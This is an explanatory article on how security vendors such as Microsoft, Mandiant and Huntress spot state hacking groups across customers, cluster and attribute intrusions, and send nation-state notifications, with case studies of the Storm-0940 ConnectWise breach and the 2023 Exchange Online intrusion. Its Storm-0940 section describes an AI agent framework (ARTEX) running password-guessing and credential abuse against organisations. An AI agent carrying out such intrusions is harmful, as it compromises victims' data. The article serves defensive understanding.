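# How security vendors spot state hackers across their customers and warn the targets

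## What do security vendors collect, and what is a nation-state notification?

Companies that sell email, cloud storage and security software see attacks on all their customers, while an organisation watching its own computers sees only attacks on itself. The larger companies employ analysts who follow particular groups of hackers for years, including groups that work for governments. When those analysts find a government's hackers targeting a customer, the company may warn the customer. Microsoft, Google (which owns the investigations firm Mandiant) and the security company CrowdStrike are among the companies with the widest view of attacks.

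Security vendors collect telemetry, the records that software, devices and cloud services send back to their vendor about what happens on them. Most of it is routine, such as a record that an employee signed in at 8:52 on a Tuesday. Microsoft (2026) counts more than 165 trillion security signals a day. These include signs of 4.7 million newly blocked malware files and 31 million "identity risk detections", which are roughly sign-ins that look as if someone other than the account's owner made them. A year earlier the daily figure was "more than 100 trillion", according to Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025). These totals are a poor guide to how much Microsoft catches, because a "signal" has no standard size, but they explain why software, rather than a person, looks at nearly all of the data first.

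### One intrusion, from first sign-in to discovery

Norvik, an invented company with 600 employees, designs ship engines and rents its email and file storage from Microsoft. Its separate space within that shared cloud service is called a tenant. Norvik's administrators can open its mailboxes and logs but not those of a neighbouring shipyard, even if the same data centre holds both.

On 3 March an engineer at Norvik receives a convincing email and types a password into a fake sign-in page. The next morning someone uses that password to enter the engineer's mailbox from a rented server abroad. The cloud service records that the sign-in succeeded, along with the time, account and internet address.

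The intruder finds remote-access instructions in the mailbox, and on 11 March reaches one of Norvik's file servers and starts a small program. The server runs endpoint detection and response (EDR), a sensor that records activity on laptops and servers, raises alerts and lets defenders intervene. The sensor records which program started, what launched it, which files it opened and what address it contacted, and raises a low-priority alert. Norvik's two-person IT department gets forty such alerts that week, and nobody opens this one.

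The intruder copies out engine drawings through April. On 12 May, a technician wonders why a file server sends so much data at night and finds the old alert, and Norvik hires an investigation firm. The investigators recover the address of the rented server and the fingerprint of the program. The fingerprint is a short string of characters computed from the file's contents, and it is identical for every copy of the file. Both the address and the fingerprint are indicators of compromise, traces of an attack that others can search for. If the shipyard finds the same address in its own logs, it has probably been attacked too.

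Indicators go out of date when an intruder rents another server or alters the program. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's yearly account of its investigations, argues that defenders can no longer rely on indicators alone and should also look for behaviour that departs from an organisation's normal pattern (Kutscher, 2026). At Norvik, that might have meant noticing the night-time traffic in April.

The intruder was inside the network for 69 days before being detected, from 4 March to 12 May. This period is called the dwell time. Published figures are usually medians across many cases, as Reed (2023) explains of Mandiant's method. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a global median of 14 days for intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before, but 122 days for espionage. Much of the gap exists because ransomware gangs often announce themselves when they ask for money, while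 spies have no reason to. The true figure for espionage could well be longer, because intrusions that nobody discovers aren't counted.

### Three vantage points

Three kinds of company could have seen part of what happened at Norvik, and each would have seen a different part.

Platform owners run the services their customers work on. The main examples are Microsoft and Google, which hold sign-in records, mail and the logs of their cloud services. Microsoft would have had a record of the sign-in on 4 March. For some intrusions, the platform owner's record may be the only one. SecurityWeek describes Microsoft's findings on Void Blizzard, a Russia-linked group that steals passwords, logs in to a victim's hosted email or document store, and automates the download of everything the account can open. The group also used legitimate programming interfaces to list the mailboxes and files it could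 reach. An intruder who works this way doesn't need to run a program on any of the victim's own machines.

A platform owner can also follow one group from customer to customer. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes a state group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940. The group used ARTEX, an AI agent system, to speed up a supply-chain compromise involving ConnectWise, which makes software for firms that manage other companies' computers. The compromise let the group abuse application credentials, the secrets that programs use to sign in, across Microsoft 365 environments.

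Google also sees state hackers' activity through its consumer products. *Protecting users from government-backed hacking and disinformation* (Huntley, 2019) reported that Google's Threat Analysis Group was then tracking more than 270 targeted or government-backed groups from over 50 countries, across products including Gmail, Drive and YouTube. Because Google runs an app store, it can also see attempts to publish malicious apps. In November 2018, the Russian group Sandworm broke into an app developer's systems, added a backdoor to one of the developer's real apps, signed it with the developer's own key and tried to publish it in Google's store. A check of the signature alone would have passed the app, but Google's staff caught it at upload and no user installed it.

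The sensor vendor, such as CrowdStrike or Microsoft (with Defender), sells the EDR software. This software records which processes ran on a machine, which files they touched, and where they connected. At Norvik, the sensor vendor would have had a far more detailed record of the events of 11 March than the platform owner. But a sensor covers only the machines on which a customer has installed it, and some equipment cannot run one. Mandiant names two examples: appliances that sit between a network and the internet, and hypervisors, the software that runs many virtual servers on one physical machine.

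Both kinds of vendor can see threats across many customers, which no single customer can do. For example, Microsoft (2026) reported that a set of malicious browser extensions posing as AI assistants had reached nearly 900,000 installs and more than 20,000 enterprise tenants. Any one of those organisations could have counted only its own installs.

Incident responders investigate after an intrusion. Mandiant, the best-known incident response firm, reports more than 500,000 hours of investigation in 2025. Its staff examine disks, memory and whatever logs the victim kept, and they can often work out how the intruder got in, where they went next and what data they took. No other source gives evidence this detailed, but it exists only for victims that hired the firm, usually because they already suspected something. Mandiant's statistics therefore cover only discovered intrusions at organisations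 able to pay for an investigation.

The responder also depends on which logs survive. Mandiant warns that the usual 90 days of logs is too short for the most patient intruders, some of whom stay for over a year, and that skilled intruders clear logs as they go. At Norvik, if the technician had looked a month later, a 90-day log would no longer have held the sign-in of 4 March, and the investigators might never have learned how the intrusion began.

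Microsoft fills all three roles, since it runs the platform, sells the sensor and investigates incidents with its own teams. Google runs a platform and owns Mandiant. Microsoft (2026) argues that combining telemetry from machines, identities, email, cloud services, applications and networks can reveal attacks that analysts miss when they study each source alone. Microsoft sells products that combine this data, so it has an interest in the claim, but the Norvik case shows why it is plausible. A foreign sign-in on 4 March could be an engineer on holiday, and an unfamiliar program on 11 March could be a new tool, but seeing both at the same company within a week is enough reason to call the company.

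### What the notification means

A nation-state notification is the warning a vendor gives a customer when it believes a government is behind the activity against them. Microsoft (2021) says it sends one whenever an organisation or individual account holder is "targeted or compromised by observed nation-state activities", to give the customer the information needed to investigate. It had sent more than 20,500 in the preceding three years.

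The word "observed" in that definition limits the promise to activity Microsoft has seen, so not receiving a notification is weak evidence that nothing happened. The term "nation-state" is defined broadly. Security Affairs' *Microsoft to notify Office 365 users of nation-state attacks* quotes the company's definition from the same year: threat activity that comes from a particular country with the "apparent intent of furthering national interests". Under that wording, Microsoft has to judge where the hackers are and what they seem to want, but it does not have to show that a government employs them or gave them an order.

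The phrase "targeted or compromised" covers two different situations. A customer is targeted when the vendor has evidence that the group tried to get in, for instance with a phishing email or repeated password guesses, and compromised when it has evidence that the group succeeded. A targeted customer should strengthen sign-in security and check for other attempts, while a compromised customer must remove the intruder and find out what the intruder read.

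Most warnings seem to concern attempted attacks rather than breaches. In June 2021 Microsoft's *New Nobelium activity* (2021) described password-guessing attacks by Nobelium, the Russian group behind the SolarWinds intrusions of 2020. Most of the targets were not breached, and Microsoft knew of three that were. It contacted all of them through the same notification process. Across Russia-based groups, Microsoft put the success rate of attacks at 21 percent in the year to June 2020 and 32 percent in the year after. At Google, Huntley found that over 90 percent of the users it warned in the third quarter of 2019 had been targeted with emails meant to steal their passwords. That figure does not show how many of the attempts worked.

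A higher compromise rate does not necessarily mean that attackers have become more skilled. Microsoft noted a July-to-September quarter in which the rate rose. Attackers had run fewer mass campaigns, which produce many failures. A group that sends ten thousand clumsy emails will look less effective than one that sends ten careful ones, and will generate far more notifications.

A "targeted" message also doesn't rule out a compromise. The vendor may know that an attempt on its own service failed but be unable to see the customer's other systems. When Microsoft first announced its warnings in *Additional steps to help keep your personal information secure*, it told recipients to make sure that their computers and other devices were free of malware too.

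Customers get little information to judge the warning by. Microsoft said in the same announcement that it would call an attacker state-sponsored when the evidence "reasonably suggests" it, but would not give detailed information about the attackers or their methods because evidence in an active investigation may be sensitive. Yahoo's *Notifying our users of attacks by suspected state-sponsored actors* (2015) promised a "high degree of confidence" in its warnings but also kept the reasons private, so that attackers could not learn how Yahoo detected them.

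Just Security's *Your Account May Have Been Targeted by State-Sponsored Actors*, a legal analysis of these early warnings, defends the secrecy. Companies sent each warning privately to one customer, named no country and asked only for protective steps, so a mistake did little damage and modest evidence might be enough. A security firm that publicly accuses a named government needs stronger evidence, because the accused state may retaliate, and a government that wants to justify sanctions needs stronger evidence still. This argument seems right for a person who spends ten minutes changing a password, but it is less convincing for a company that may have to pay for an investigation because of a warning it cannot check.

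### Who began to send them

Google's *Security warnings for suspected state-sponsored attacks* (2012) made it the first of the large companies to announce such warnings. From 5 June 2012, it said, users it believed to be targets of state-sponsored attackers would see a banner, which did not necessarily mean that anyone had hijacked their account. The other large companies followed more than three years later. Facebook announced its warnings in October 2015, for accounts it believed a suspected government hacker had entered or tried to enter, The Washington Times (2015) reported. Within weeks, the warnings had reached US State Department officials who worked on Iran and the Middle East, according to Just Security. Twitter warned some users in mid-December without having announced a policy. Yahoo announced its warnings on 21 December, and Microsoft announced its own on 30 December after a Reuters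 report on the compromise of Hotmail accounts in 2011, according to MCPmag's *Microsoft Will Notify Users Targeted by State-Sponsored Cyberattacks* (2016).

Microsoft's 2015 policy covered personal accounts, including Outlook.com mailboxes and OneDrive files. By 2021 its definition of a nation-state notification also covered organisations, and Security Affairs reported that year that Microsoft was adding an alert for suspected nation-state activity "in the tenant" to its security portal for business customers. At a firm like Norvik, the alert would go to the same two people who had forty others to read that week.

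## How does a vendor recognise one attacker across many customers?

The vendor that makes Norvik's sensor stores the unread alert of 11 March with its other customers' alerts, so its analysts can check whether the same program or rented server has appeared elsewhere. They start from one odd event, identify anything the attacker might reuse, search other customers' records for it, and group the matches as an activity cluster. Months or years later, they may conclude that one group is behind two clusters, or that the group works for a government.

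### From one odd event to a cluster

An event looks odd only to someone who knows what is normal. In October 2026 the security company Huntress found a backup application requesting access to customers' Microsoft 365 data from a server at a commercial hosting company. The credential was genuine, and the request needed no user, device or second sign-in step. But the application's legitimate requests normally came from private addresses inside Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026). Anyone who saw just one of the unusual requests at a single company could easily have attributed it to a change at the backup provider.

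The analyst then lists the traces. At Norvik, the address of the rented server and any web domains the intruder registered count as infrastructure. The small program on the file server is a tool. Habits are harder to write down, but they include the order in which the intruder ran commands, which folders came first, and how the stolen files were packed. Timing covers the intruder's working hours and the gaps between actions. In the backup case, the attacker reached each tenant a few seconds after the last, which Huntress took as a sign that a script was working through a list.

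The vendor then searches every other customer's stored records. To search for an address, the analyst looks up which customers recorded a sign-in from it and when. To search for an attacker's habit, the analyst has to write a rule that describes the behaviour, then check how many innocent administrators it also matches. Both searches cover only the period for which the vendor has kept data, and only the customers who send it the right kind of data.

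The rarer a trace is, the more strongly finding it at two customers suggests a single attacker. Several customers of a hosting company may use the same address in turn, and hackers also share resources. Microsoft's *Chinese threat actor Storm-0940 uses credentials from password spray attacks* (2024) found that multiple Chinese groups were using passwords obtained through a single covert network, so two organisations attacked with those passwords may have had different intruders. Other traces belong to one attacker alone, such as the stolen signing key in the 2023 Exchange Online intrusion. Most traces fall between these extremes, so analysts look for several that point to the same attacker.

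When enough clues match, analysts open a cluster. *Going ATOMIC* (Berninger, 2019) describes Mandiant's clusters, which hold the actions, infrastructure and malware directly linked to one intrusion or campaign. Mandiant labels each new cluster UNC, for "uncategorized", followed by a number. In early 2019 it had about 50 named groups and thousands of unnamed clusters. Analysts give a cluster its own name when they understand how the group operates at each phase of an attack and have tied it to a state-aligned programme or a criminal operation. Otherwise the cluster may stay as it is, grow, or merge with another.

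Microsoft labels a new or unknown cluster with the word Storm and a four-digit number until it has high confidence about who is behind it. It then either merges the cluster into a known group or gives it a permanent name whose second word shows the group's origin, such as "Typhoon" for China. In August 2024, Microsoft gave Storm-0558, the group behind the Exchange Online intrusion, the name Antique Typhoon.

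Provisional names let a vendor publish details of an attacker before it has determined who the attacker is. Shortly after the SolarWinds compromise of 2020, Mandiant released details of the attacker under the label UNC2452. It merged UNC2452 into APT29, a Russian group it already followed, only many months later, according to *Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution* (Collier and Ronis, 2023). In the meantime, defenders could search for UNC2452's traces without knowing which group had left them.

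If analysts merge clusters of activity too readily, the resulting cluster mixes several groups and its profile fits none of them. Collier and Ronis say this happened to "Winnti", a name that different companies applied so loosely that it lost most of its meaning. If analysts are too cautious, they leave two halves of one campaign in separate clusters, and what they learn from one set of victims doesn't help them find the rest.

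### How similar are two clusters?

Nobody can compare every pair by hand when there are thousands of clusters, since even one thousand make 499,500 pairs. So Mandiant built a similarity score, which it put into use in December 2018. Berninger explains the score in enough detail to work through an example.

The method treats each cluster as a document divided into topics such as malware, infrastructure and methods. Each topic lists terms and how often analysts recorded each one. Suppose a vendor holds 1,000 clusters and wants to compare the one from Norvik with one from the neighbouring shipyard and one from an insurer. The invented figures below cover only the malware topic.

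| Program | Clusters that contain it, of 1,000 | Rarity weight | Norvik | Shipyard | Insurer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Custom program | 4 | 5.521 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Remote-control tool | 200 | 1.609 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Password-stealing tool | 500 | 0.693 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The rarity weight is the natural logarithm of the number of clusters divided by the number that contain the program. The custom program's weight is ln(1,000 / 4) = 5.521. A program found in every cluster would have a weight of ln(1) = 0, so it would not count.

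Each program's score in a cluster is its share of that cluster's malware records multiplied by its rarity weight. The custom program makes up 2 of Norvik's 10 records, so it scores 0.2 × 5.521 = 1.10. In the order of the table, Norvik's scores are (1.10, 0.32, 0.42), the shipyard's are (1.10, 0, 0.55) and the insurer's are (0, 0.64, 0.42).

The method reads each set of scores as an arrow and measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. This measure, the cosine similarity, is 1 for arrows in the same direction and 0 for clusters with no program in common:

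similarity = (sum of the products of matching scores) / (length of one arrow × length of the other)

For Norvik and the shipyard, the sum is 1.10 × 1.10 + 0.32 × 0 + 0.42 × 0.55 = 1.44. Dividing it by the product of the arrows' lengths, 1.22 and 1.23, gives 1.44 / (1.22 × 1.23) = 0.96. For Norvik and the insurer, the same steps give 0.41.

The rarity weights account for nearly all of the difference between the two scores. Without them, the similarities would be 0.95 for the shipyard and 0.92 for the insurer, because all three intruders used the same common password tool heavily. The lengths of the arrows don't affect the score, so a new cluster with five records can still score high against a group with five thousand. Berninger lists connecting small new clusters to known groups as one of the main uses.

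The vendor still has to combine the topic scores into one. Mandiant first took a plain average, but its analysts felt that malware and methods should count for more than server locations or target industries, and they could not choose weights free of their own bias. So Mandiant took random samples from its best-documented groups and treated each as a new cluster, so it knew which pairs came from the same group. It ran a regression on thousands of these pairs to get the weights. If the weights were 0.5 for malware, 0.3 for infrastructure and 0.2 for methods, and the shipyard scored 0.96, 0.80 and 0.50 on those topics, its total similarity to Norvik would be 0.82. An insurer that scored 0.41, 0 and 0.50 would total about 0.3.

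The samples come from known groups that Mandiant's analysts defined, so the model learns to reproduce the analysts' earlier decisions, including their mistakes. It also learns from groups with plenty of recorded evidence, whereas the hard cases are those with little. Berninger acknowledges that staff enter information inconsistently and that the model used the date when someone recorded an event rather than the date when it happened. The article names the measures Mandiant used to test the score but gives no results for them. It does report that the score helped to find or justify dozens of merges in its first months, with analysts making the final decision. The company valued the method enough to patent it. The patent, granted in 2022 and credited to Berninger and Vengerik, covers a matrix of similarities between clusters.

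Sodja, Carroll, Turcotte and Neil of Microsoft published a method for a slightly different problem, estimating which known group an intruder is likely to be from what it has done so far. They use a Bayesian network, a statistical model in which the probability of each technique depends on the group and on the other techniques already seen. Analysts supply starting estimates, such as how often a group that scans a network goes on to move through it, and these are then adjusted using past incidents.

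A simplified calculation shows why the combination matters. Suppose a group is behind 1 percent of a vendor's incidents, and a certain technique appears in 60 percent of the group's intrusions but only 10 percent of everyone else's. Seeing that technique raises the probability that the group is responsible from 1 percent to about 6 percent. Seeing three such techniques raises it to 69 percent if they are independent. But if two of the three always occur together because one tool does both, the second adds no information and the correct probability is 27 percent. The network is designed largely to avoid this double counting.

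In Microsoft's example, the model recognised a ransomware group two minutes into an attack, analysts confirmed it and warned the customer, and the customer stopped the attack before the group could encrypt anything. Microsoft chose this single case, and its account doesn't give a false alarm rate. Ransomware groups also attack many victims for money in much the same way, so the model has more to learn from than it would with a patient spy.

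Independent research suggests that behaviour alone is often not enough to identify a group. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (2025) examined the behaviours listed for hacking groups in two collections of threat intelligence. It found that 64 percent of groups had no behaviour unique to them, even after it added exploited vulnerabilities and further techniques from more reports. A combination of common techniques may still single out a group, and vendors hold private data that such collections lack. But the finding is a reason to be careful with any claim that an attacker "behaves like" a named group when no address, file or credential supports it.

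Other vendors score the evidence rather than the resemblance. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, gives each piece of evidence default scores for its source's reliability and its own credibility. Hilt's *Threat Attribution Framework* sets out Trend Micro's framework, which has a temporary stage between clustering and naming and includes a test for analysts' bias.

### From a cluster to a state

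Collier and Ronis divide attribution into three tiers. Tactical attribution groups related traces together. Operational profiling adds what the attacker can do and how it tends to behave. Strategic attribution identifies the people responsible or their sponsor, and it needs far more staff and better data. Many defenders can stop at tactical attribution, because a company can block an address and remove an intruder without knowing who sponsored the operation.

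A vendor that sends nation-state notifications must also link the attacker to a government, but it doesn't have to know which unit of that government is responsible. Collier and Ronis separate confidence from specificity: analysts may be highly confident that a Russian state sponsor is behind an operation but much less sure which Russian group carried it out. This may be why Storm-0940 still has a provisional name. Microsoft has traced the group's activity back to 2021 and was calling it Chinese by 2024. That year, while the name was still provisional, Microsoft notified the customers the group had targeted or compromised.

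Google's platform labels attributions by confidence, which a group's name alone doesn't show. According to Google's *Suspected Attribution*, "Mandiant Confirmed" means full confidence that activity belongs to a group, "Mandiant Suspected" means high or moderate confidence in a link, and "Possible Association" means low confidence.

Group names differ between companies. The group that Mandiant called APT29 and Microsoft called Nobelium became ICE RELIC under Google's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026). The system keeps the UNC label for clusters in the early stages of investigation. Google warns that exact comparisons between companies' groups are rarely possible, because no two organisations see the same activity. Each company defines a group by the victims it can see, so Microsoft's "Storm-0940" and Google's nearest cluster could share some intrusions but not all.

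### How likely is a first detection?

Before a vendor can recognise one attacker across many customers, it has to notice something at one of them. Its chance of doing so depends on how many organisations the attacker breaks into.

Suppose a state breaks into k organisations in one campaign. A vendor covers a share c of them, and at each covered victim it has a chance d of detecting the intrusion. The chance of detection at any one victim is then c × d. If what happens at one victim has no bearing on what happens at another, the chance of missing all k is (1 − cd)^k, and the chance of at least one detection is:

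1 − (1 − cd)^k

With illustrative values of c = 0.3, d = 0.1 and k = 100, the vendor has only a 3 percent chance of detecting the attacker at each victim, but its chance of at least one detection over the whole campaign is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95 percent. By this estimate, a large campaign is very hard to hide, even from a mediocre detector.

That comforting result depends on independence, which is doubtful. A vendor's customers run the same sensor with much the same detection rules. If an intruder's method triggers no rule at the first victim, it will probably trigger none at the fiftieth. In the extreme case, detection works at every covered victim or at none, and d is the chance that it works at all. The vendor then needs the method to be a visible one and at least one victim to be a customer, so the chance becomes:

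d × (1 − (1 − c)^k)

With the same values this never exceeds 10 percent, however many organisations the attacker breaks into.

| Victims (k) | Independent detections | All or nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | 26% | 9.7% |
| 23 | 50% | 10% |
| 100 | 95% | 10% |

Across 100 victims, both versions average three detections. The vendor usually detects a few victims in the independent version, but in the all-or-nothing version it detects about thirty in one campaign out of ten and none in the rest.

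Real campaigns must lie somewhere between the two. If half of them used methods with a 19 percent chance of detection at each covered victim and half used methods with a 1 percent chance, the average would still be 10 percent, but the chance of at least one detection among 100 victims would be about 63 percent. Several things make detections more independent. Customers configure their systems differently, some employ people who read low-priority alerts, and intruders make mistakes at one victim that they don't make at the next. An intrusion also has several steps, and the vendor needs to notice only one. A new method that works against a whole product makes detections less independent, and a well-funded state is the kind of attacker most likely to have one. Mandiant and Microsoft published their methods without figures that would show how strongly detections are correlated, so the 95 percent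 is best read as an upper limit for these values.

The first discovery matters so much because it shows analysts what traces of the attacker to search for. Suppose one of the 100 victims is discovered. About 30 of the other 99 are the vendor's customers, and a search that finds 80 percent of those would expose about 24 more victims, even though the detector that caught one victim in ten has not improved. The vendor's own search cannot reach the roughly 70 victims who are not customers.

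The trace can also come from a victim or a rival company. Even when a vendor's own detection has missed a campaign at every customer, a single address from one of these sources can let it identify two dozen victims.

### Storm-0940 and ConnectWise

In October 2026, part of the evidence came from outside. Storm-0940 usually gets in by guessing passwords or exploiting internet-facing systems. It then stays inside by adding its own credentials to OAuth applications, which are programs that the customer has already authorised to open its data. From September 2026 it ran much of this work through ARTEX, in which a planning agent chooses the next step, worker agents carry it out, and every result goes into a shared map of the target.

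Microsoft watched the group guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations over four days ending on 14 October (Kapko, 2026, *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*). Microsoft counted more than 151,000 failed attempts and no successful ones. More than 111,000 of the failures fell on 11 October, and 48 accounts received over 1,000 each (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*). An attack this noisy is close to the independent version of the formula, because lockouts alone might lead any of the eight organisations to investigate.

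The activity on the next day, 15 October, was quieter and far more damaging. ConnectWise sells a service that backs up customers' Microsoft 365 data, which requires its application to read and write their mailboxes and files. Someone had taken control of the application's identity. Between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC, Huntress saw the application request access to one tenant after another from the unfamiliar hosting company. Customers could not have caused this, because the credential was stored in ConnectWise's own tenant.

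Huntress then looked for the address elsewhere, as analysts do with any trace. On 13 and 14 October, someone had already used it to guess passwords at four law firms, locking two accounts. By 19:00 UTC on 16 October, Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins in 162 tenants.

Microsoft also used IP addresses to link the two halves of the campaign. Reports of the ConnectWise compromise on 15 October listed addresses in the same range as the server behind the password guessing. On 16 October ConnectWise shared an address that exactly matched the server's, according to IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026). Microsoft says that after taking over the ConnectWise applications, the AI agents "continued to use the same IP range" to enter customers' environments (quoted in Coker, *Microsoft: Chinese State Actor Used AI to Compromise ConnectWise Tenants*,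 2026). On 21 October Microsoft publicly named Storm-0940.

This is good evidence that one operator was behind both. Anyone can rent a server from a hosting company, but it's unlikely that an unrelated attacker took over the same server within a day or two and went after the same kind of account. It's harder to judge from outside whether that operator was Storm-0940, a group active since 2021. Storm-0940 has long used the same methods, guessing passwords and adding credentials to applications, but other groups do both. News reports of Microsoft's findings explain the match of addresses much more fully than why Microsoft attributed the password guessing to Storm-0940.

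The published totals count different things. Microsoft's largest figure is more than 2,250 tenants, which the group "reached" at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute. Coker describes these as tenants the group tried to sign in to, and Microsoft has not said how many the group compromised. Microsoft says only that most of the targeting failed, that the group gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations", and that a successful sign-in doesn't prove theft. Huntress's 162 are the confirmed sign-ins it could see by the second day. In November, Security Buzz's *One Stolen ConnectWise Credential Reached Nearly 1,000 Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) gave a figure between the two.

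The figure of 2,900 per minute is probably a brief peak that Microsoft applied to the whole campaign in its summary. Kapko reports the same number as the peak rate of failures during the earlier password guessing, which involved eight organisations, not 2,250. All 151,000 failures were spread over four days, but at a steady 2,900 per minute they would have taken only 52 minutes.

Recognition was quick by the standards of espionage but slower than the attack. In several cases the group went from first targeting an organisation to holding privileged access in under three hours. Huntress reached its count of 162 tenants about a day and a half after the burst of requests it had traced. ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity on 15 October, found the misuse of its application identities on 17 October and took services offline that day. At this speed, vendors that match traces across customers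 can warn most victims only after a break-in, and they mainly protect customers the attacker has not yet reached.

A third company, Wiz, searched the environments it could see for the group's techniques and indicators, and found the same infrastructure and tools in attempted attacks on other IT and software vendors, according to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026). Across these targets, the agent consistently downloaded the code and documentation that the web application exposed within minutes of first contact, and studied them before it attacked.

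Much of that consistency may come from the software, which makes it less useful for recognising an attacker. A Chinese developer published ARTEX in July 2026, and people had copied the code more than 12,000 times by the time it became closed-source on 8 October. Arete, an incident response firm, was tracking about 4,100 internet addresses that might host it. In November, Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) described a separate cluster, Storm-3358, that was using the same framework against financial firms for money. Analysts who grouped intrusions by tool would have put spies and financial criminals in the same group.

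Of the traces attackers leave, habits have long been the hardest to change, because they come from people. When an AI agent chooses the commands and sets the pace, unrelated groups that run the same agent may show nearly the same habits. A human operator still picks the targets, rents the servers and decides what to take, and Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* found signs of a person steering the scripts in the ConnectWise attack. Mandiant's scheme gives a widely used program a rarity weight near zero, and an attack style that thousands of people can download would deserve the same.

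## What did the 2023 Exchange Online intrusion show?

In May and June 2023 the Chinese group Storm-0558 read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. All the mailboxes were in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, so every message the group copied left through Microsoft's servers. The State Department noticed the campaign before Microsoft did, even though Microsoft was about as well placed to notice it as a vendor could be.

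The fullest account of the case is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of US officials and private-sector security specialists that reviewed major cyber incidents. It interviewed 20 organisations, including Microsoft, some of the victims and Microsoft's main rivals in cloud services. The Board said Microsoft cooperated fully.

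### How the group got in

When someone signs in to a cloud service, an identity system checks the password and issues a token, a short piece of data that names the user and carries a digital signature. The mail service then checks the signature instead of asking for the password again. Microsoft makes the signature with a secret signing key, and anyone with a copy of that key can forge a valid token for any user the key covers. They don't need a password or have to run anything on the user's computer, so an EDR sensor there would record nothing.

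Storm-0558 had a copy of a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts such as Outlook.com mailboxes. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced consumer keys by hand at the time, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them altogether after a large outage linked to the manual process. Staff got no automatic alert that an old key was still valid.

Even so, the key should have been useless against the State Department, because organisations' accounts use a separate set of keys. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains that the company moved its mail systems to a shared list of both kinds of key in 2022. The developers wrongly assumed that a software library checked which accounts each key could sign for. Together, both mistakes let the stolen key open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

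### Why a customer noticed first

The State Department's security staff had about three years' experience with unusual mailbox access. They had listed every application that normally opened the department's mail and written rules that raised an alert when an unlisted application appeared or a familiar one changed its pattern. One of these rules, which they called "Big Yellow Taxi", used a log named MailItemsAccessed, which records each time a person or program opens items in a mailbox. Microsoft sold that log only in a premium audit product, which State had because it paid for the more expensive G5 government licence.

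On 15 June, State Department staff noticed unusual access to the mail system, and the next day a detection rule called Big Yellow Taxi raised several alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had given false alarms before. The analysts rated it a moderate event but investigated anyway and called Microsoft the same day. The alert at Norvik was fairly similar, but nobody opened it.

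The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI said in their advisory *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023) that they knew of no audit log other than MailItemsAccessed that would have caught the intrusion. CISA later rebuilt most of the attack in a test and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in that log. The evidence would therefore have existed at every victim that had the log. According to the Board, few if any of the other victims had it, and the log is so large that few organisations with access to it studied it closely.

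State's one real advantage over Microsoft was that it only needed to know what was normal at State. An application that should never access a diplomat's mailbox may routinely access mailboxes at an insurance company. False alarms also increase with the number of customers. A rule that produces one a month at a single department would produce 100,000 a month across 100,000 organisations. Microsoft therefore could not simply have run Big Yellow Taxi on all its customers.

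But Microsoft had its own records of the tokens it had issued, which were a better resource than State's list of applications. According to Microsoft's technical analysis of July 2023, the company's analysts found some days after State's call that the credentials in use did not match any token in those records. Nothing in the analysis suggests that this comparison needed information from State. Microsoft seems to have had no automatic process for making it.

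Google makes a similar comparison, which shows that it is practical. After Chinese hackers broke into Google in 2009, the company rebuilt its identity system to rely as far as possible on credentials that it records in a database when it issues them. A forged credential has no entry there. The Board learned about the controls at Microsoft's rivals from the rivals themselves, who had an interest in looking better than Microsoft. But its central point doesn't depend on what they said: Microsoft accepted tokens it had never issued, and an alert for tokens that didn't match how Microsoft generates them would probably have exposed the intrusion without any customer's help.

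Microsoft's chances of detecting the intrusion at different victims were also far from independent. All the victims used its service, so its coverage, c in the earlier formula, was 1. If it again had a one-in-ten chance of detection at each victim, it would have had a 90 percent chance (1 − 0.9^22) of noticing at least one of the 22 intrusions if detections were independent, but only a 10 percent chance if it would notice either all of them or none. The real case was close to all-or-nothing, because the same faulty check accepted the same kind of forged token everywhere. State's rule did not fail along with Microsoft's checks because it tested for something else.

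### From one report to 22 organisations

The State Department could see only its own mail. After the call on 16 June, Microsoft could look for the same intruder at every customer, although it needed ten days to find out what to look for.

Microsoft recognised the group, Storm-0558, before it understood the method. The Board says Microsoft identified servers already associated with the group, while Microsoft's technical analysis attributes the recognition to the group's established way of working. The servers were easier to recognise because, Microsoft believes, an earlier disruption of the group's covert networks had forced it to use less well-hidden ones. By mid-July Microsoft had listed 30 proxy servers that relayed the group's traffic and 8 more that the group had set up to use its tokens. Most of the group's activity also took place during office hours in China, Monday to Friday.

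Even then, Microsoft expressed only moderate confidence that Storm-0558 was based in China, but high confidence that it was a distinct group. Based on its own investigations, Google later linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the hackers who had broken into Google in 2009.

Microsoft at first wrongly assumed that Storm-0558 was stealing genuine tokens from infected devices, because the group had stolen tokens before. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) followed Microsoft's initial advice and spent the first two days of its investigation collecting victims' devices, but found nothing useful.

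When the analysts found that the tokens were missing from Microsoft's records, they considered forgery. They first suspected a stolen key for organisations' accounts, but on 26 June they discovered that the signatures came from the 2016 consumer key. An investigation ran through the night, and on 27 June Microsoft gave the incident its highest urgency rating. Staff eventually listed 46 hypotheses about how the group could have got the key, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption.

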